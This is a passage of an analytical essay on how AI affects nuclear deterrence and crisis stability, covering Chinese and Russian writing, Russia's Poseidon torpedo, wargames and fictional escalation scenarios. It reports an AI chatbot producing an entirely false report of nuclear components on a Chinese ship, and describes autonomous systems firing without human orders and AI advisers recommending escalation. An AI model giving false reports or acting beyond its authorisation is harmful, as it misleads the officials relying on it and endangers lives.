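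The American ability to track Soviet submarines is a closer parallel to AI capability, because satellites couldn't photograph it either. Soviet leaders learned of it from spies, and might otherwise have felt safer than they were. A secret AI program could likewise cause no alarm for years, then cause great alarm once someone revealed it.

By late 1984 the KGB had given scientific and technical intelligence the same priority as RYAN, largely because it feared an American breakthrough in weapons technology. Fear of this unseen threat led to more spying on research, which is much less dangerous than arming bombers. But the fear grew while relations were starting to improve and KGB officers were losing interest in the threat of a surprise attack. The Soviet case offers no example of a government that suspects an unseen threat to its deterrent during a crisis, when it has no time to find out whether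 the threat is real.

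## Finding out how nuclear-armed states read AI today

Historians of the Soviet war scare could compare what officials said in public with what they told each other in secret. Anyone assessing a rival's fears today must rely mostly on its public statements and the weapons it builds.

### Chinese writing on American AI

*AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) describes a close Chinese counterpart to the argument about State A's tracking system. In August 2018 Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng, writing for a security centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argued that AI could be dangerous even if it only made a country's retaliation less credible, without destroying its ability to retaliate. They wrote that American work on tracking mobile launchers had made both China and Russia more worried about their retaliatory forces, and that a state in this position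 might have to choose between attacking too early and losing the war. But they also thought that better reconnaissance could give distrustful governments more reliable information about each other, and that defenders could attack the enemy's sensors or deceive them.

Later Chinese authors worry about AI-guided attacks as well as tracking. Alex Lewis Richter surveyed their work in 2025 for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute. A 2021 article in *PLA Daily*, the newspaper of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), warned that drone swarms could get through layered air defences and strike China's nuclear forces pre-emptively, giving an enemy "unilaterally assured destruction". Analysts at the National University of Defense Technology feared that an AI-enabled cyber attack could paralyse nuclear systems before anyone had identified the attacker. In 2025 scholars in Shanghai counted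 American use of AI in the United States' own NC3 as a threat to China's second-strike capability, though American officials might regard that use as purely defensive.

Other Chinese experts are doubtful. One pointed out in a 2020 article that drones with conventional explosives can't destroy reinforced silos, have a shorter range than ballistic missiles, and would struggle to find launchers in mountain caves. He or she also thought that nobody could deploy enough underwater drones to cover the oceans. A scholar in Beijing was more worried about submarines in 2024, because China has only a few missile submarines and they perform worse than those of other nuclear powers. Both of RAND's camps, the Complacents and the Alarmists, therefore have members in China.

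This agreement between Chinese and American experts is weaker evidence than it looks because the two literatures aren't independent. Saalman notes that Chinese academics draw on Western writing and study American systems closely, so some of them may be repeating American warnings. A fear that began with an American article can still affect Chinese policy.

AI also seems to be a secondary cause of China's nuclear build-up. Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States* traces the main problem to the large gap between the Chinese and US arsenals. According to Semafor's *China's nuclear thinking has shifted*, Tong Zhao, a Carnegie Endowment scholar who works from Chinese sources, thinks Chinese leaders built more weapons largely because they believed China's apparent weakness was encouraging the United States to be assertive. Leveringhaus (2025) adds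 a domestic motive, since the Communist Party under Xi Jinping has given nuclear weapons unprecedented political and social value.

*China and America Are Courting Nuclear Catastrophe* (Zhao, 2026) reports that American officials estimate China has almost tripled its warheads since 2019. In March 2026, China announced that it would "strengthen and enlarge" its strategic deterrent. If Zhao and Leveringhaus are right, much of this growth would have happened without American AI. An assessor who attributed all of it to fear of tracking software would overestimate what a promise about that software could achieve.

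### Russian writing and the meaning of deterrence

Russian leaders describe Western AI and autonomous weapons as direct threats to Russia's security, and often say Russia must catch up. *Waltzing into uncertainty* (Zatsepina 2026) collects their statements. In 2021, experts at a Defence Ministry research centre wrote that Russia should "definitely" use AI to analyse the situation for decisions about strategic nuclear forces, with officials keeping the final say. Russian specialists still debate whether to automate parts of early warning and NC3. There is less direct evidence that Russians fear for their mobile launchers. Chen and Zhu say they do, but they are Chinese scholars describing Russian fears.

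Russian statements are also easy to misread because the Russian idea of deterrence is different. In English, deterrence usually means a threat that a state carries out only if its opponent attacks. The Russian word *sderzhivanie* is closer to "restraining" or "holding back", and it includes steps taken in advance, in both peace and war, to limit what an opponent can do. These steps range from diplomacy and information operations to conventional strikes and possibly nuclear use. Russia's 2024 nuclear policy also aims to keep opponents uncertain about the scale, time and place of retaliation, whereas Western governments generally prefer an opponent to know what to expect.

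If Russia moved missile units during a dispute to restrain NATO, an American analyst might put the probability of such a move at 0.90 for a government planning an attack and 0.10 for any other government. An analyst who began with a 2% estimate that Russia was planning an attack would then raise it to 15.5%, as happened when State A moved its drones close to State B's launch sites. But if *sderzhivanie* makes such moves common among Russian leaders who don't plan to attack, the probability for other governments might be 0.60 in Russia's case, and the estimate should rise only to 3%. Better satellite pictures wouldn't correct the analyst's mistake, because it would be about Russian habits.

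Zatsepina gives a real example of this kind of mistake. Western analysts have often assumed that Russia wants low-yield nuclear weapons because the United States would have no similar weapon to answer with. The specialists Michael Kofman and Anya Fink find no such reasoning in Russian doctrine. They think Russian planners rely on the United States having less at stake than they do in a war near Russia. Zatsepina worries that AI systems built on one country's assumptions would repeat such errors faster and make them look objective. Her argument is conceptual, and she makes no claims about what AI systems Russia has installed.

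The contrast between the two traditions can also be exaggerated. In his Berlin memo to Kennedy, Schelling discussed using nuclear weapons, rather than just holding the threat in reserve. The words still matter because they affect what each government considers normal behaviour in a crisis.

### American readings of Chinese AI

American officials have sometimes said little about AI in China's nuclear forces. The Defense Intelligence Agency's 2024 report on rivals' nuclear weapons did not mention AI in its pages on China, according to CEPA's *China, the US, and Averting Nuclear Götterdämmerung*. *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (2026), from the Center for Global Security Research at an American nuclear weapons laboratory, is also measured. It judges that China is probably moving towards launching its retaliation on early warning of an attack, and probably isn't seeking as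 many weapons as the United States. How much checking China would require before a launch remains uncertain.

Some American commentators assume much worse. *In the Age of AI, Will Machines Start a Nuke War?*, a commentary from the Pacific Research Institute, a Californian think tank, presents China as preparing for war and expecting AI to help it choose when, where and with what to strike. It also includes the claim that China routinely threatens to use nuclear weapons first, although China has had a declared policy of no first use since 1964. Like the *PLA Daily* article, the commentary takes a technology that both countries are developing and assumes that the other country wants it for a surprise attack.

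Chinese and Russian planners also have evidence from American operations. The introduction to a 2026 collection of essays, *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, records that the US government has acknowledged using cyber capabilities in its 2025 attack on Iranian nuclear facilities and against Venezuela in January 2026. It also includes a warning from American strategists that sensors, AI and precise conventional weapons together may endanger mobile nuclear forces, and a Chinese officer who fears this can cite them.

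### Sincerity, bargaining and budgets

The warning about drone swarms in the *PLA Daily* article may have been sincere. It may also have been meant to discourage the United States from building them, or to win money for Chinese air defences. The text would look much the same in each case. Russian statements are similarly hard to interpret. Officials say that Russia is falling behind in AI, which is a good argument for a larger budget, but a deputy defence minister also said in 2021 that Russia had enough potential to lead the world.

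Under the Russian military principle of "reflexive control", Russia tries to shape the information an opponent receives so that the opponent chooses what Russia wants. A Russian general who describes American AI as a mortal danger may therefore be reporting a fear or trying to make Americans hesitate.

Official wording can mislead too. In November 2025 China published a white paper on arms control. Jiang (2026), in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, describes it as the first to give a chapter to space, cyberspace and AI. The white paper called for human control over "relevant weapons systems" but, unlike Xi and President Biden in 2024, did not single out nuclear weapons. Saalman sees this as a sign that China's position could change. That is possible, but China had used almost the same phrase at the United Nations in 2021, and a chapter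 on all military AI would naturally use broad language.

Even sincere authors may not know what their government thinks. According to Zhao, many top Chinese officials and experts are uninformed about the country's nuclear strategy. A Chinese scholar's essay may therefore be more like the opinions from RAND's workshops than a leaked war plan. It shows which arguments are circulating, but not which ones the leadership accepts.

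An armed force's purchases are better evidence, because they use money it could have spent on something else. CSET's *China's AI Arsenal* (2026) notes that researchers at Georgetown University examined thousands of requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. In ChinaTalk's *China's Nuclear Shadow*, Fiona Cunningham, whose book *Under the Nuclear Shadow* (2025) is about China's cyber, anti-satellite and missile forces, explains how to work with open PLA documents. Public requests still leave a large gap, since the PLA is unlikely to advertise its most secret nuclear work. *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2025) points out that both China and the United States remain opaque about AI in their nuclear command systems.

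The best evidence that a state's fear is sincere is an expensive weapon that would make little sense without that fear. Casey reasoned the same way about Soviet preparations in 1984, and Russia has since built such a weapon.

### Poseidon

The idea of a giant nuclear torpedo goes back to the 1950s, when it was an alternative to missiles for delivering a heavy warhead. In July 2014, Russia began building a submarine to carry a modern version. Russian television showed a briefing slide about the weapon, then called Status-6, in November 2015, in what most Western observers thought was a deliberate leak. The slide gave a range of up to 10,000 kilometres, a depth of up to 1,000 metres and a speed of up to 185 kilometres an hour.

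In 2018 Putin publicly announced a nuclear-powered torpedo, later named Poseidon. Geist and Lohn explain it as a response to American counterforce and missile defences, which Russia could not match. Missile defences can't stop a torpedo, and Poseidon's reactor gives it enough range to cross an ocean. It needs some ability to steer itself because radio signals travel badly through water.

The Poseidon has since moved much closer to service. In October 2025 Putin said that a submarine had launched one and that the torpedo's reactor had run for a time. *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time* (Nilsen, 2026) reports that the first purpose-built carrier, the *Khabarovsk*, began sea trials on 17 August 2026. The *Khabarovsk*, originally due to enter service in 2020, reportedly carries six torpedoes and will join the Pacific Fleet. A second submarine is under construction, and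 Russia plans a third.

On 26 July 2026, Putin said that the Poseidon project was in its final stage and that Russia was working to put the weapon on combat duty (Петров, *Беспилотный подводный аппарат "Посейдон" вскоре поставят на боевое дежурство*, 2026, for the Russian news site Vesti). According to the Chinese outlet Phoenix, Russian experts expect the first patrols before 2030 and give a speed of 110 to 130 kilometres an hour, well below the figure on the slide (凤凰网, *核弹头+核动力！“波塞冬”鱼雷将成俄军水下反击王牌*, 2026).

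At that speed, a Poseidon would need more than three days to travel 10,000 kilometres, while a land-based missile would need about half an hour. A torpedo launched from Russian waters would therefore be nearly useless for destroying American missiles before the United States could fire them. It makes much more sense as a way to guarantee retaliation, and Nilsen also calls it a second-strike weapon.

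An analyst could treat Poseidon as mild evidence against a Russian plan to strike first. Suppose a government planning a first strike would have a 30% chance of building such a weapon, and a government without such a plan, which might fear an American strike, would have a 60% chance. An analyst who initially put the probability of a Russian first-strike plan at 2% should then lower it to about 1% after seeing the weapon.

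Western readers mostly saw the Russian system as a doomsday weapon. The name fairly describes what the system would do, since it would arrive after an exchange of missiles and devastate a coast, but the name is misleading if readers infer that only an aggressor would want one. Russia apparently interpreted American defences as preparation for a disarming strike, and Western observers then saw the Russian response as a new threat. Each side may have misread weapons that the other considered defensive.

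Russia has done much to encourage the Western reading. In July 2026 Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, said life in Britain should be as difficult as possible and that Poseidon was best suited to this. Захарова (2026), in *На Западе слова Путина о "Посейдоне" восприняли как предупреждение*, reported his remarks alongside a British newspaper's description of the weapon as frightening. Russian experts also say Poseidon could attack groups of warships and wait silently on station for a signal. A Poseidon waiting 500 kilometres from a coast could reach it in about four hours, which is still slow for a surprise attack but leaves much less time to find the weapon.

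A weapon can be meant for retaliation and still help its owner threaten others. If Poseidon made Russian leaders certain that they could retaliate, they would have less reason to fear an American first strike but might also take greater risks in a dispute. Western governments therefore have some reason to worry even if they accept that Russia built Poseidon out of fear.

### Do insecure states take greater risks with AI?

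Poseidon is an important case for Horowitz's prediction, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, that a nuclear-armed state will use AI more dangerously if it is less confident in its second-strike capability. A state that fears losing its leaders or weapons within minutes may accept software that sometimes fails, because the slow, human-run procedures that a confident state can keep might leave it unable to retaliate at all. He thinks the danger is greatest while a technology is new and people overrate it.

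The public record supports him only in part:

| State | Confidence in retaliation | What it has done | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | High | Chose a crewed nuclear bomber and promised to keep people in nuclear decisions | Yes |
| Russia | Lower | Built Perimeter and Poseidon, and is debating more automation | Yes |
| China | Low for decades, perhaps rising | Is building early warning and faster response, but endorsed human control in 2024 | Partly |
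| India | Unclear | Says almost nothing about nuclear AI | Unknown |
| Pakistan and North Korea | Probably low | No confirmed AI system in nuclear command | Unknown |

The United States considered flying its new B-21 bomber without a crew. Robin Rand, the general in charge of the Air Force's nuclear forces, said in 2016 that he liked having a "man in the loop", particularly for nuclear missions. Russian sources have speculated about uncrewed nuclear bombers. This contrast fits the prediction well, but Horowitz was already considering the Russian and American cases when he made it, so they aren't an independent test of it.

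He also offers a different explanation for the contrast. Authoritarian leaders often distrust their own soldiers and may want machines that can't disobey an order. Russia is authoritarian and worried about American power, while the United States is a democracy with a secure arsenal, so comparing the two can't show whether insecurity or the type of government matters more.

India might help to separate these explanations, but its government discloses very little. In 2003 it announced that only a council chaired by the prime minister could authorise nuclear use. Saalman found that a 2022 report from India's defence production department covered many military uses of AI without using the word "nuclear". Official statements concentrate on guarding borders and fighting terrorism, and retired officers and academics do most of the writing on AI and nuclear weapons. There are signs that India uses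 AI in manufacturing nuclear-capable missiles, which is very different from letting AI influence a decision to launch them.

Pakistan and North Korea should be the strongest cases, since Horowitz names them as states that might find automation tempting, but he doesn't describe a system that either has built. North Korea has grounds for concern about its command network, and Chinese analysts cite American attempts to sabotage North Korea's nuclear programme by cyber attack as a warning for China. But an assessor who assumed that North Korea had automated its forces would be treating Horowitz's prediction as evidence that it had come true.

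China is the most informative test. It kept its no-first-use policy through the decades when, by Wu's calculations, its odds of retaliating were poor. More recently it has tried to respond faster. The 2020 edition of a major Chinese military textbook treats rapid response and land-based missiles on high alert as necessary and contains very little about false alarms, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*. Chinese experts also see AI as a way to sort warning data and suggest responses, though some worry that an enemy could deceive it.

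If Horowitz is right, China should become more cautious about automation as its larger arsenal enters service and its confidence grows. So far, China's arsenal, early-warning network and expert interest in AI have all been growing. That counts against the prediction unless Chinese leaders still doubt that the larger force would survive an American attack.

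## Judging how AI-driven actions will look during a crisis

A rival can study a new capability for years, but in a crisis it may have only minutes to judge what someone has just done with it. Even a well-meant action can alarm a rival. Swaine (2026), in *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, describes a closed-door crisis simulation from the 2010s in which the American team moved an aircraft carrier away from a dispute between China and the Philippines. The Americans expected the move to reassure the Chinese team, but it deeply alarmed the Chinese, who thought the carrier was now ideally placed to launch combat operations and less exposed to attack.

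Both teams knew where the carrier was and disagreed only about why it had moved. AI makes intent harder to judge because software may redirect a drone or fire a weapon for reasons that no official can immediately explain, whereas a carrier moves on someone's orders. An assessor therefore has to work out what the acting state means by an action, what the other side can see of it, and what further evidence would clarify the intent.

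### Drones and sensors near nuclear bases

Suppose that during a crisis, State A sends more drones to watch the garages of State B's 60 launchers. State A may only want to know whether State B is dispersing them. But State B sees State A collecting up-to-date locations for the launchers, which State A would need for a disarming strike.

Software can make surveillance look more like preparation for a first strike. Suppose State A has 50 drones watching 100 military sites, five of which are launcher garages. If it spread the drones evenly, two or three would be over the garages at any time. But if a program sends drones wherever it detects unusual activity, 20 of them might gather over the garages on the morning that the crews start their engines. An attacker would want drones there at that moment, even though nobody in State A's government chose to send them.

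State B can learn more from State A's weapons than from its drones, because drones can't support a disarming strike unless missiles or aircraft are close enough to hit what the drones find. If the extra drones are also watching ordinary barracks and airfields, that would suggest general surveillance.

Close observation can also calm the observer. During a recent crisis between India and Pakistan, analysts reportedly used software to clarify what was happening at Pakistani bases. This made them less likely to mistake routine movements for nuclear preparations.

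### Weapons that act without a political order

When an autonomous system fires by mistake, the other side sees an attack that the system's government did not intend. The Hoover Institution at Stanford University built a wargame around this problem. In *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, Keating (2026) describes playing it in Washington in autumn 2025 with a group of political staffers and China specialists. They acted as senior Chinese generals advising President Xi in an imaginary crisis set in May 2026.

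In the script, the United States announced new anti-aircraft and anti-ship missiles for Taiwan. China responded with large exercises, and the Americans sent a carrier to exercise with Australian and Japanese forces. A Chinese maritime militia then fired on an American helicopter without hurting anyone. The Chinese naval commander asked to switch on a new AI hub that could coordinate the defences of every Chinese ship in the region, tell friend from foe and fire at threats. It had reached 95% accuracy in tests but had never been used in combat.

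The players switched the hub on but required a human order before it fired. A few days later it malfunctioned, opened fire on an American ship and killed several people. American ships began joint patrols with Taiwan's navy, and Chinese intelligence reported that the US president was close to a formal alliance with Taiwan.

The organisers wrote the malfunction into the script, so the game can't be used to estimate how likely such a failure is. It is better evidence of what people choose under pressure. Keating reports that every group kept the human-order setting, however bad the crisis became, but his own group still wanted the system on. The setting did not help the American side interpret the shot, because the Americans could see only that a Chinese ship had fired.

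Keating also thinks people regard automation as an escalation in itself (Anderson, Keating and Patja, 2026, *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of AI, with Joshua Keating*, podcast). He had asked a former head of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, how he would react if North Korea fully automated its nuclear launches. The former commander doubted North Korea would do this, but said that if it did, he would recommend a much more aggressive American nuclear posture. A government that hands authority to software may therefore provoke a reaction before the software does anything.

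Some governments might want that reaction. In the podcast *Automating Nuclear Threats in the Age of AI*, Schwartz, Horowitz and Panda (2026) examine how automated launch decisions could make nuclear threats more credible. Horowitz had earlier imagined Kennedy telling the Soviet Union in 1962 that American ships would automatically fire on any vessel that ran the blockade of Cuba. Such a threat is hard to doubt because nobody has to decide to carry it out. But a government that has made it can hardly claim that a later shot was an accident, and a rival may think that a government that really has lost control is bluffing.

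An observer's best evidence of whether an action was an attack or an accident is what happens next. A deliberate attack usually has other parts, such as further strikes, jamming or aircraft already in the air. After an accident, a government can switch the system off, pull the ship back and hand over its records. Pulling back is the most convincing of these because a real attacker would lose the advantage of surprise by doing so.

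### How machine speed removes the pause

All this evidence takes time to appear. Suppose one of State A's ships fires on one of State B's. State B's analysts think there was a 50% chance of this happening if State A is planning an attack, and a 2% chance, through some accident, if it isn't. Their estimate of the probability that State A is planning an attack rises from 2% to 34%.

Within an hour, State A disowns the shot, switches the system off and withdraws the ship. The analysts think 10% of attackers would do this, compared with 80% of other governments, so their estimate that State A is preparing an attack falls from 34% to 6%. If they have to advise their leaders after ten minutes, before they have seen this response, they must use the 34% estimate.

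The difference matters more if something else goes wrong. Suppose State A's drones then move close to the launch sites, which the analysts had judged nine times as likely if State A was planning an attack than if it was not. This would raise an estimate of 34% to 82%, past the lower of the two thresholds for a pre-emptive attack calculated earlier, but would raise an estimate of 6% only to 36%.

Faster warfare leaves both sides less time for explanations. The US National Security Commission on AI, quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023), expected automation to speed up war, "reducing the time and space available for de-escalatory measures". Keating gives a hypothetical example from Stephen Herzog, a specialist in nuclear proliferation. The United States tries to hit a Chinese target with a conventionally armed intercontinental missile, but the launch fails. AI battle-management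 software then picks the next best weapon, on a submarine just off the Chinese coast. The choice is efficient, but it leaves China seconds rather than minutes to decide whether it is under nuclear attack.

The usual comparison is with the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs reacted to one another and the Dow Jones share index lost nearly 9% within minutes, then recovered in less than an hour. A "flash war" would be harder to reverse because nobody can cancel a missile strike the way an exchange can cancel a trade.

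Johnson (2024), in *Revisiting the 'stability–instability paradox' in AI-enabled warfare*, uses a fictional scenario set in 2030 to show how such a war might unfold. In it, China and the United States have both rushed AI advisory systems into service before finishing testing them.

| Time in the story | Fictional event |
|---|---|
| 06:30 | A Taiwanese patrol boat collides with an uncrewed Chinese surveillance vessel and sinks it |
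| 07:15 | Cyber intrusions increase, and Chinese mobile launchers make suspicious movements |
| 07:25 | On the advice of its AI system, the White House sends an autonomous bomber over the Taiwan Strait |
| 07:40 | China's system raises its warning of an American pre-emptive strike |
| 07:50 | Chinese military leaders authorise a conventional attack on American forces in the Pacific |
| 07:55 | The American system recommends a limited nuclear response |

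A nuclear exchange follows and kills millions. Humans approve every major step, though in China military leaders authorise the conventional attack. Neither side uses fully autonomous weapons, so both could have kept a human-control pledge throughout. The Americans intend the bomber as a show of force. The Chinese authorise their attack 25 minutes later, and nobody asks in that time what the flight was for.

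Johnson offers the story as a way to test assumptions, not as a forecast. The leaders in it accept their software's advice each time, whereas in 1983 Petrov and the Soviet General Staff doubted a computer warning and were right. The story is more useful for finding moments when a pause would have helped than for prediction. The earliest comes just after the collision, when each government could still have treated it as a coastguard matter.

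### Conventional strikes that hit nuclear forces

In a conventional war, State A might bomb one of State B's airfields because aircraft there are attacking its troops. If some of those aircraft can also carry nuclear weapons, State B sees an attack on its deterrent. This is entanglement, and AI makes such strikes more likely by lengthening the list of targets. American forces used AI to help generate about 1,000 targets on the first day of the 2026 campaign against Iran, which has no nuclear weapons. In a war with a nuclear power, if 1% of the targets on such a list had a nuclear role, State A would hit ten of those on the first day, perhaps without any official having considered them together.

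Old data can have the same effect. Keating reports that a targeting mistake in the Iran campaign killed at least 175 people, most of them children, at a school in Minab. He said later that the cause seemed to be outdated information that showed the school as a military target. It isn't clear whether AI played a part. Outdated information can also fail to show that a bunker began storing warheads last year.

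Hirsh (2025), in *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think*, reports that experts are most troubled by how hard it has become to keep nuclear and conventional targeting decisions apart. Russia and China also have missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, and Russia has fired its Oreshnik missiles at Ukrainian cities with conventional warheads.

A second fictional scenario by Johnson combines an entangled target with a weapon acting on its own. China invades Taiwan, and a group of its drones, out of contact with their controllers, attacks an American carrier without a human order. The United States sends a bomber to make a limited conventional strike on Yulin, the naval base on Hainan Island that houses China's missile submarines. American leaders intend a proportionate response, but Beijing sees an attempt to destroy its sea-based deterrent. It attacks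 American bases in Japan and Guam and explodes a nuclear weapon high above the Pacific near Hawaii. China also intends the explosion as a signal, but the Americans can't tell that it is one.

The fictional American planners chose one of the worst possible targets for a strike meant to send a limited message. To judge a real strike, an observer could ask how much of the nuclear force it threatened. Attacks on one mixed-use airfield fit a conventional campaign, but simultaneous attacks on submarine bases, warhead stores and early-warning radars would be much harder to explain that way.

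### Two attacks in 2025

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service attacked Russian strategic bombers with 117 small drones, which it had hidden in lorries and launched near several air bases. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that it had hit up to 20 and destroyed about ten. Ukraine had an ordinary military reason to attack the bombers, because Russia had been using them to fire conventional cruise missiles at Ukrainian cities, but some also belonged to Russia's strategic nuclear forces.

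AI apparently had a supporting role. According to the Ukrainian security service, operators controlled the drones remotely, and AI guided some of them along planned routes after they lost their signal. People had chosen the targets and spent about 18 months preparing the operation.

Russia's published nuclear policy allowed for nuclear use if an enemy attacked facilities that its nuclear forces needed for retaliation. Russia responded with conventional missiles and drones, and announced no change in its nuclear alert. The raid left Russia's silos, submarines and mobile launchers untouched, and Ukraine had no nuclear weapons to follow up with. The same raid by a nuclear-armed rival would have been far more alarming, so Russia's restraint is weak evidence of how State B would react to State A.

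The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 is a closer parallel, because both have nuclear weapons. India began on 7 May by striking what it called terrorist camps, and on 10 May it hit Pakistani air bases. One of the bases, Nur Khan, is in Rawalpindi, near the headquarters of the organisation that manages Pakistan's nuclear arsenal. Rumours spread that India had also hit a suspected nuclear store in the Kirana Hills. An Indian air marshal denied it, and the International Atomic Energy Agency said that no Pakistani nuclear facility had leaked radiation.

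On 10 May Pakistan's military announced a meeting of the National Command Authority, which controls the country's nuclear weapons. The defence minister then said the authority had not met and had no plans to. A ceasefire began the same day. The announcement may have been a warning to India, a message to Washington or a result of confusion.

In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball warns that autonomous weapons with AI-enabled targeting could attack "nuclear weapons-related infrastructure", and writes that India launched such an attack in this war. This goes further than the known facts. The claim about infrastructure has some support because the Nur Khan air base is near a nuclear headquarters, but the base is also a conventional target, and India has not admitted to hitting a nuclear site. The known facts also don't establish that AI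 chose the target or that the weapons were autonomous.

Keating thinks India and Pakistan were probably the first two nuclear powers to fight each other using AI, both in their weapons and in the false material they spread. False reports flooded social media in both countries and pushed each towards a more aggressive position. Pakistani leaders therefore had to interpret the strike on Nur Khan while much of the information around them was unreliable.

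### Warning and analysis tools that misread the other side

An AI tool can also cause a crisis by misleading its own government. One example is the false report about a Chinese ship in the spring of 2026. According to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026), summarising CNN's reporting, an analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific asked a chatbot to examine the ship's manifest during the war with Iran. The resulting report of nuclear weapon components was "entirely false" (The Jerusalem Post, *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*), but US forces had already begun planning to intercept the ship.

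The American officials would have meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Chinese officials would have known that the ship carried nothing of the kind, so they would have seen American forces seize it on an invented charge, and might reasonably have taken the charge for a pretext. They could have learned that it was not a pretext only if the United States had shown them the evidence or accepted an inspection.

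Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, points out that the mistake happened under direct human supervision. He also treats it as an incident that could have led to human extinction, but the boarding of one merchant ship is far from that outcome. His point about supervision is stronger. A supervisor who reads only the finished report has no independent way to notice the error, but a second analyst reading the manifest might have caught it.

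Early warning raises the same problem and leaves less time to check. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) accepts that AI could recognise an attack sooner, giving leaders more time to decide. It also identifies the difference between peacetime and crisis data as a key obstacle to using AI safely in nuclear decisions.

The earlier example shows how much damage this difference could do. When State B's launchers left their garages in a crisis, State A's analysts assumed that 90% of attackers and 30% of other governments would do the same, and their estimate of an attack rose from 2% to 5.8%. A program trained on quiet years might have learned that a government with no plan to attack disperses its launchers only 1% of the time. Given the same movement, it would estimate a 65% chance that State B was planning an attack. That is above State A's 40% threshold for pre-emption,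 so the error would be enough to produce a recommendation for war even if the sensors had worked perfectly.

### Software that simulates an enemy's intentions

Newer tools that use generative AI can go beyond detecting movements and produce detailed stories about what an enemy wants and how a crisis may develop, complete with maps, animations and probabilities. Critics fear that such stories make extreme outcomes seem more likely than they are. If a model's stories keep including a Chinese nuclear response to American naval patrols, planners may start to treat that response as normal, although nothing has happened to make it more likely. Models' training data may add to the bias, because people have written far more about wars and escalation than about crises that ended quietly.

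These tools may also hide doubt. After the United States bombed Iran in 2025, Iran attacked an American base in Qatar while avoiding casualties. Human analysts recognised this as restraint, but a program that sorts actions into hostile and peaceful might have labelled it aggression. Johnson told Keating that an AI built around fixed goals may overlook chances to de-escalate even when it works as designed. If both governments use such tools, each may raise its alert because of a simulation, and the other's program will then count the alert as evidence of hostility. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, add that AI can overwhelm leaders with information during a crisis.

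Other scholars think the same technology could help prevent war. Holmes and Wheeler argue that AI's unemotional analysis could help leaders understand how a crisis looks from the other side, and so leave more room for restraint. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* describes simulations of American nuclear strategy, including a conflict over Taiwan in 2030, that use military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from human exercises. Their stated purpose is exploration rather than prediction. A program that listed the ways a Chinese admiral could interpret the carrier's move might have helped the American team in Swaine's simulation.

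Leaders also don't always hurry when AI advises them. In a 2024 wargame about Taiwan hosted by the Carnegie Endowment, players delayed decisions while they examined the reasoning behind the AI's recommendations. Such a delay could be helpful or dangerous, depending on how soon they had to act.

The two sides disagree mainly about how people will use the tools, and neither has evidence from a real nuclear crisis. An officer who asks for the most likely enemy plan will get one vivid story and may forget other explanations. Asking for five innocent explanations of the same movement, and for the evidence that would rule out each one, gives the officer a better chance of noticing a mistake. Asking several models adds less than it seems to, because the answers of models trained on much the same writing may match because of a shared flaw.

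## Testing the judgement with wargames and experiments

Leaders face each real crisis only once, so nobody can learn what they would have done if their rival's AI had been weaker. Researchers can approximate that comparison by putting many similar groups through the same invented crisis and changing one fact about the AI for some of them. The players know that nobody will die, which may make them bolder or more careless than real leaders, but differences between the groups can still show which facts affect the players' decisions.

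### A rival whose AI is unknown

*Algorithmic Stability* describes two crisis games that Benjamin Jensen, Yasir Atalan and Jose Macias ran in early 2023 at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington. The 29 players each had at least ten years' experience in national security. They advised Green State, whose ally, Orange State, had a maritime dispute with Purple State. Green and Purple both had nuclear weapons and could retaliate after a first strike.

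The organisers divided the players at random between two rooms and gave both the same briefing, except for the intelligence on Purple State's AI. One room learned how far Purple had built AI into its armed forces and government, which was about as far as Green had. The other room knew that Purple had such AI, but not how much or how Purple used it.

Purple's moves followed a script that escalated over three rounds, whatever the players did. In the first round, a political crisis, each player chose three responses from a menu of 24, which had six levels of severity each for diplomacy, information, military force and economic pressure. In the second round, Purple fired cruise missiles at Orange's bases and killed four Green advisers. In the third, it attacked Green's intelligence satellites, early-warning radars and bomber bases with conventional weapons. A nuclear power might mistake this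 kind of attack on entangled forces for the start of a first strike.

In the first round, players in the two rooms didn't differ significantly in the kinds of response they chose or in average severity. But players who didn't know the extent of Purple's AI made 60% of their choices at the third of the six levels, compared with 36% in the other room, where players more often chose the mildest level. CSIS interprets this as probing, with players pushing a little harder to find out what Purple could do. In the later rounds, both groups gave similar estimates of the risk that their own responses would lead to nuclear escalation. In the third round, though, the players who didn't know the extent of Purple's AI chose significantly stronger conventional strikes. They argued that a hard blow might end the war sooner and make up for what they didn't know.

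With about 14 players in each room, the games could reliably detect only very large effects. If not knowing about Purple's AI raised the share of players who chose a forceful response from 25% to 75%, a study of this size would have about three chances in four of finding a significant difference. If the rise was from 30% to 60%, which would matter a great deal in a real crisis, the chance would be no better than about one in three. The games are therefore fair evidence that not knowing doesn't have a very large effect on how experienced officials begin a crisis, but poor evidence that it has no effect.

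The positive results are also uncertain. The 60% and 36% are shares of choices, not players, with 23 choices in one room and 14 in the other. Each player made three choices, and the players in a room discussed the crisis together, so one persuasive person could have influenced several others. The third-round result is one of at least six comparisons between the rooms. Even if ignorance had no effect, six independent tests would have about a 26% chance of producing at least one significant result.

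CSIS concludes that the balance of AI capabilities did not change how players managed the crisis. The games' design does not support so broad a conclusion, because it varied only what players knew, and no player faced a rival with stronger or weaker AI. Purple's AI also posed no particular threat to Green's nuclear forces, so Green was never in State B's position. Jensen, Atalan and Macias themselves call for more players, more non-Americans and more levels of AI capability.

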